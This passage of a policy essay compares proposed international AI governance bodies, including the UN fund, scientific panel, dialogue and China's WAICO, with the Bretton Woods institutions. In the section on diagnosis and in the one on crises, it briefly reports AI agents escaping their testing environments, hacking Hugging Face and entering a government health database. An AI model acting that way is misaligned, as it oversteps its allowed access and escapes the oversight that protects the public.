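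HLAB's example of how an institution might grow stronger, the control of chemical weapons, also differs from Bretton Woods. States first restricted these weapons in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, went further in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. This took 94 years and several treaties, whereas Keynes had counted on creating everything at once.

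Guterres is among the leaders who have called for a new Bretton Woods moment, but those calls concern the world's financial institutions. When he launched the UN's dialogue on AI in September 2025, he spoke of laying the "cornerstones of a global AI ecosystem" and did not mention Bretton Woods (*Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*).

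### The global fund and the World Bank

Of the recommendations, the global fund for AI most closely resembles something agreed in 1944. Like the World Bank, it would help countries obtain what they could not get on reasonable terms elsewhere. HLAB wanted it to "put a floor under the AI divide" by providing shared compute, data sets, models and testing tools.

The two institutions would raise and use money very differently.

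| | World Bank under its 1944 charter | Global fund for AI, as HLAB proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $9.1 billion in subscriptions from the countries at the conference | $350 million to $1 billion a year |
| Source | Member governments, in fixed amounts | Governments, companies and others, in cash or in kind |
| Borrowing | From private investors, on members' credit | None proposed |
| Support | Loans, normally for specific projects | Shared resources, in some cases for a fee |
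| Control | Member governments | A board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies |

The Bank could borrow because its members had promised to cover its debts if necessary. HLAB's fund would have no such promise, so it could spend only what donors gave.

Donors may not give much to a fund for AI. HLAB examined the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN development work, and found that about 16 donors gave it $57.7 million in 2023. Companies contributed a total of $83,155 since 2017 and nothing in 2023. An AI fund might do better because technology companies could donate spare computing time instead of money, but HLAB did not propose requiring them to.

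The sums are also small compared with the cost of compute. HLAB mentioned a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run for a language model. At that price, $1 billion a year would pay for about 14 runs. HLAB wanted the fund to support small and medium-sized models, such as one that could train farmers in their own language, and to let developers adapt existing open models. It did not intend the fund to compete with training runs of that size.

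At the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres set a higher target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations (2026). That would cover three to nine years of spending at the rates HLAB had estimated. He had also suggested methods that resemble the World Bank's more closely, including concessional finance (money on easier terms than the market offers). In September 2025 he said he would soon begin consultations on the fund, and in July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations soon, as UN News' *Guterres* reports.

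### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments moved faster on the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. They endorsed the general approach in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, the month HLAB published its final report. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres welcomed the decision in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025).

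The Panel has 40 members, within the range of 30 to 50 that HLAB had suggested. They assess the evidence on AI and report to the Dialogue every year. The Dialogue is open to all countries and includes companies, researchers and civil society. It meets once a year, although HLAB had wanted it to meet twice a year.

The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew 170 countries, according to *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a commentary by Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora (2026). This was almost four times as many as attended Bretton Woods, and enough to include many of the 118 countries that HLAB had found were in none of the major initiatives. Guterres asked governments to agree on how to test AI systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. By then, more than 20 countries had supported his network for building AI skills and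 capacity, which follows another HLAB recommendation.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora led the discussions on safety in Geneva, so they had reason to present the meeting favourably. They considered it an important first step but identified a basic weakness. The Panel's scientists and the Dialogue's diplomats worked separately, with no formal way to bring the scientists' evidence into the negotiations. They wanted the UN to create one before the next session, in New York in May 2027. They also asked for a common baseline of safety rules, which the UN would assemble from existing agreements, and a trust fund to help poorer participants attend.

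The Dialogue therefore has nearly universal participation but very little authority. The IMF began with fewer countries but could refuse to lend to members that broke its rules.

### The call from Barbados

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, with more than 250 participants (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that at the summit's close Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. The UN's own news service described a more modest request, that states begin discussions, in a report republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

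The UN secretary-general suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Testing and independent oversight are close to the stronger functions that HLAB had reserved in case AI became more dangerous. But countries could agree on a framework without founding an organisation, and national authorities could do much of the testing.

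A year is a short time for this, compared with the almost three years spent drafting the 1944 charters. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to press the matter.

Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. The summit's closing document called for more investment in AI capacity in the global South but did not commit anyone to fund it.

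### WAICO

China meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and President Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and its stated aim is to ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

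WAICO is closer in form to the Bretton Woods institutions than anything the UN has created for AI. Governments signed an agreement establishing it as a separate organisation with its own members, and it is headquartered in the country that led the project, as the IMF is.

Much less is known about how it will work. A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, which compared the proposal with 14 other AI agreements and bodies. They gave one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, funding, a voting procedure and a settled list of members. WAICO scored one out of five, while the UN's Panel and Dialogue together scored three. The signing has since produced a founding agreement and a list of members. Xinhua's announcement did not mention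 a budget, voting rules or any power over members, all of which the IMF's charter had settled before the first country joined.

Xinhua named only six of WAICO's 29 founders: China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. None of the six belongs to the G7. At least 164 of the UN's 193 members did not sign. The IMF was also founded by 29 countries, but they had to hold most of its quotas between them. Xinhua reported no similar requirement for WAICO.

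Guey and colleagues think that WAICO matters because of whom it admits and what it prioritises. They scored each initiative on how much it emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN's Panel and Dialogue 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO was open to any sovereign state, without a test of shared values. The only other initiative in the sample that combined open membership with such a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development was China's 2023 declaration, which WAICO was meant to turn into an organisation.

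The scores depend on official statements, and in WAICO's case on plans that predate its founding agreement, but they show how AI governance is becoming a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge. Guey and colleagues see WAICO as a case of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build new institutions to challenge existing ones. Guterres did not treat WAICO as a rival. In Shanghai the day after the signing, he called it a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative, according to Xinhua, and used the same speech to seek support for the UN's own network and fund.

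Like WAICO, the 1944 model had no values test for members. The governments at Bretton Woods offered the Soviet Union the third-largest quota in the IMF and did not ask it to change its political system. They asked every member for gold, economic data and a commitment on its exchange rate, and in return each could borrow from the common fund. Xinhua described no comparable exchange of obligations and benefits among WAICO's members.

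## Whether the conditions of 1944 exist for AI

The governments at Bretton Woods were finishing a world war, one of them was far richer than the rest, and they had one main problem, which was unstable money and the unemployment that came with it. Governments discussing AI in late 2026 face several problems at once and a deep rivalry between the two leading powers. Some of the conditions that helped in 1944 are clearly missing, but others exist in part, and governments or outside experts could create at least one of them fairly easily.

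### A leader willing to pay

The United States subscribed 31% of the IMF's quotas in 1944. Its lead in AI is larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters and China had 15%. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment that gives the United States $763 billion and China $97 billion.

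The United States is the dominant state in AI, but it does not want to found an international institution for it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" international control of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. He repeated this at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Common Dreams reported. On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" for AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

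The G20 is no more promising, although Fay and Medhora wanted it to create their Digital Stability Board. The United States, which is hosting the group in 2026, planned to ask members not to set up any new institutions for AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would oppose this. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

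American policy softened a little during 2026, but only towards particular countries. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said there were "potential benefits" in working with international partners on some issues and that talks with allies about certain security threats were continuing (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). Within days of his UN speech, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

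Supporters of a founding conference can reply that American policy has reversed before. The Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War, but 25 years later the country hosted Bretton Woods. This is a fair answer to the claim that a conference will never happen, but it isn't a reason to call one now.

### If compute were quota

Suppose the United States changed its mind and governments copied the IMF's voting rule, with compute in place of money. The following calculation, which is only an illustration, keeps the 44 members of 1944, their 250 basic votes each and the 88,000 votes that came from quotas. It divides those 88,000 according to Epoch AI's estimate of shares of compute for May 2025, rounded to 75%, 15% and 10%.

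| | Share of compute | Votes from compute | Basic votes | Total votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 66,000 | 250 | 66,250 | 66.9% |
| China | 15% | 13,200 | 250 | 13,450 | 13.6% |
| 42 other members | 10% | 8,800 | 10,500 | 19,300 | 19.5% |
| Total | 100% | 88,000 | 11,000 | 99,000 | 100% |

The IMF now requires 85% of the votes for its most important decisions, such as changing quotas, so any member or group with more than 15% can block them. If an AI institution used the same rule, the United States could block decisions alone. China would fall about 1,400 votes short, but could make up the difference with six countries that had no compute, only their basic votes. The other 42 members could block a decision without the United States or China if members holding more than three-quarters of the group's votes opposed it.

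The bigger problem is that the United States would also win every ordinary vote by itself, which it could not do in 1944 with 28% of the votes. Other governments would have little reason to join. White's draft capped any country's share at 20%. If an AI institution used the same cap and cancelled the excess votes, the United States and China would both end up at the cap, each with a veto.

The result also depends on whether the founders count the chips a country's companies own or the chips housed in that country. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. A 5% share would give China 4.7% of the votes instead of 13.6%, though part of that gap comes from the two estimates using different data. Delegates would still have to pick a measure, and they would argue over it much as Keynes and White differed over trade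 and gold.

### Allies and rivals

The governments at Bretton Woods were on the same side in a war, whereas the United States and China treat AI as a contest, and Washington restricts which chips China can buy. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent added that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips.

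The two countries also quarrel over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

They have nevertheless started to talk. During Xi's state visit that same month, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open the incident channel, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, and China called it the AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed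 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he said that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

In their early talks, the British and American treasuries were designing an institution. A supporter of a conference might see the talks between Washington and Beijing as the same first steps, but a hotline and an exchange of testing methods, though useful, do not require either government to accept an outsider's judgement.

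China seems more open to international oversight in principle. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes Beijing as not opposed to it within the UN. But *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China could not accept checks that gave third parties access to its models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or training processes. The paper also argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty, since it can regulate them at home.

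### A club without China

The best counterargument is that the IMF worked even though it opened without the Soviet Union, so perhaps an AI institution could open without China.

Such a club could have considerable control over AI development. According to Epoch AI's 2025 figures, about 85% of the computing performance in GPU clusters was outside China. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the United States, Taiwan and the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment joined, the club could limit chip sales to buyers who accepted its safety rules. It could also require tests before its members' companies released a model, and share compute with poorer members that agreed to the same terms.

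It could not inspect a Chinese laboratory or require one to report an accident. It also could not recall an openly released model, because anyone can copy it. Withholding chips for long enough would give China more reason to make its own. It could do little about military AI either. Kerry and colleagues think that no broad agreement on military AI is possible until the United States and China agree with each other.

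The Soviet Union's absence did not stop other members from keeping their exchange rates stable, because it had a planned economy that traded little with the West. A dangerous AI system built in China, however, could harm every member of a club that China had not joined. The Soviet precedent therefore supports a club for sharing compute or agreeing on standards much better than one meant to prevent a catastrophe.

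Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, is already something like a club, but its purpose is mainly growth. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that at the partnership's second summit, in June 2026, Helberg presented a declaration calling on governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. Members could add safety rules later, but only if the United States wanted them.

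### Diagnosis and drafts

In Ikenberry's account, the 1944 agreement depended on economists in two governments who had drawn similar lessons from the same failure. Many more governments now worry about AI than did a few years ago. It came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's high-level debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The meeting followed an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

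They drew different conclusions. Guterres spoke of agents "going rogue" and asked for a multilateral framework. President Lula of Brazil wanted rules for large technology companies. Trump said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". For many poorer countries, as Kerry and colleagues observe, AI governance is mostly part of development policy, so the main danger is being left without the technology.

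Wilkinson and colleagues think the disagreement goes deeper, because governments no longer share ways of establishing the facts. Companies run most of the tests on their own models and have commercial reasons to keep the results private. The UN's scientific panel may help. The planned exchange of testing methods between the United States and China might also help, since governments that measure a danger in the same way can at least base their arguments on the same measurements.

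A draft like White's or Keynes's would be easier to supply, though proposals for AI institutions usually stop well short of a charter. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks, that they could adopt quickly in an emergency. Experts could start drafting now without the agreement of the US or Chinese government. But White and Keynes worked for the treasuries that would have to pay, and could find out as they wrote what their governments would accept. A think tank would still have to find an official willing to adopt its draft.

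### What members would get, and from whom

Members of the IMF accepted rules on their exchange rates partly because they could borrow from it. For AI, the obvious equivalent is access to compute and advanced models. There is demand for this access. Wilkinson and colleagues report that many countries in the global South put access to infrastructure, data and compute ahead of writing their own rules. A fund could offer these resources to members that adopted safety standards and reported incidents.

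The countries that most need persuading, however, already have the compute. The United States did not need to borrow from the IMF in 1944 either, but it was willing to lend to get other countries to open their economies. For AI, the comparable benefit to the United States might be reliable knowledge of what China is building, and China might want the same knowledge about the United States. An institution that could provide this without exposing trade secrets would be very valuable to both, but it would need the kind of inspection that Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse.

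A fund would also have to obtain its compute from companies. The governments of 1944 could promise to contribute gold and manage exchange rates because they controlled both. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a forecast of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest data-centre companies in 2026. By comparison, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Regulators generally lack the staff and computing resources to test the most advanced models independently, and they often lack the legal power to demand the information needed to do so.

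One good answer to this is that there are only a few companies, and governments know where to find them. American chip controls show that a government can tell the world's most valuable company what it may sell and to whom, so the lack of control over other parts of the industry is partly a choice governments have made.

Some people in the industry are also asking for intervention. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September several industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Xinhua's report on Trump's speech. Fay and Medhora had expected the platforms to resist oversight. Support from inside the companies weakens that objection considerably, although endorsing a general slowdown is easier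 than opening one's own laboratory to inspectors. This support has not moved the White House much. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts even Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

### Time

About four years passed between Keynes's first draft and the day the IMF's charter took effect. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, report that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. They also report that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986. They expect AI negotiations to be slow, because talks on a new technology tend to drag when a few states have much larger stakes in it than others, or when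 companies know far more about it than governments.

Stanford HAI estimates that global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about 36-fold during a three-year negotiation. A charter that defined dangerous systems by their training compute would be badly out of date before countries ratified it.

Founders could write a charter that lets a board set such numbers, much as the IMF's charter left "fundamental disequilibrium" undefined. They could also start small. China signed WAICO's founding agreement with 28 other countries only a year after proposing the organization, which suggests that founders can move quickly when members are willing and the obligations are light. But an agreement with light obligations would not restrain the leading AI powers.

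### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that better summits will not overcome these barriers. They think rapid progress may become possible only when inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore, for instance after an AI failure freezes financial markets or an autonomous weapon misfires. They cite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and new rules on bank capital.

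They do not think a crisis is enough. Governments also have to see the event as a shared problem, and someone needs the recognised authority to act. Channels for coordination have to exist already, and the main powers' interests have to align, at least briefly. The opportunity passes when attention moves on. They treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

The argument explains persuasively why governments act, but its examples were chosen because a crisis produced reform, so they cannot show how often crises do. The events of 2026 are a modest test. The Security Council held a briefing after the Hugging Face attack, on the day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel that week, but nobody founded an institution. Perhaps the harm was too small and a disaster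 would have a different effect, but no one can plan a conference around that possibility.

Their case studies also suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions and expertise instead of creating new ones. This counts somewhat against a founding conference and in favour of giving stronger powers now to bodies such as the national AI security institutes, which could act in the first days of an emergency, before diplomats had met.

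### One body or many

Even if governments cannot repeat 1944, they may not need to. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect a regime complex instead of a single body and see three advantages. Different bodies can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Each can have members suited to its task, so a small group can move ahead where a universal one would stall. Governments can also begin with voluntary agreements while treaties remain out of reach.

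Kerry and colleagues call attempts to consolidate AI governance premature. They compare a network of institutions to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails, and they think some duplication is a useful way to test what works. They admit that the internet also spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security afterwards, which might be too late with AI.

Cihon and colleagues argue that a central body could have more influence than scattered ones. The WTO became so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered institutions can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of replacement chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and the problem took decades to correct. A single body also costs less to attend,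 which matters to countries that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

Cihon and colleagues worry that a central body would be slow to create and hard to change, and that a prominent failure could discredit later attempts. They also describe a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

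The IMF eased this trade-off by offering members benefits in return for accepting strict rules, and by limiting itself to one field. A central body for all of AI would lack these advantages, but a body that only lent compute from a shared pool to members that met safety conditions could have them. It could also operate within a regime complex, as the IMF has always operated alongside other economic institutions.

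The existing regime complex is developing the faults that Klein and Patrick predicted. They warned in 2024 that dissatisfied states would create rival bodies, and two years later China founded WAICO while the United States promoted Pax Silica. Klein and Patrick recommended wider participation on some issues to moderate such rivalry. The UN's Dialogue provides this, and the incident channel connects China and the United States directly, but neither gives anyone the authority to settle conflicts between the rival groups' rules.
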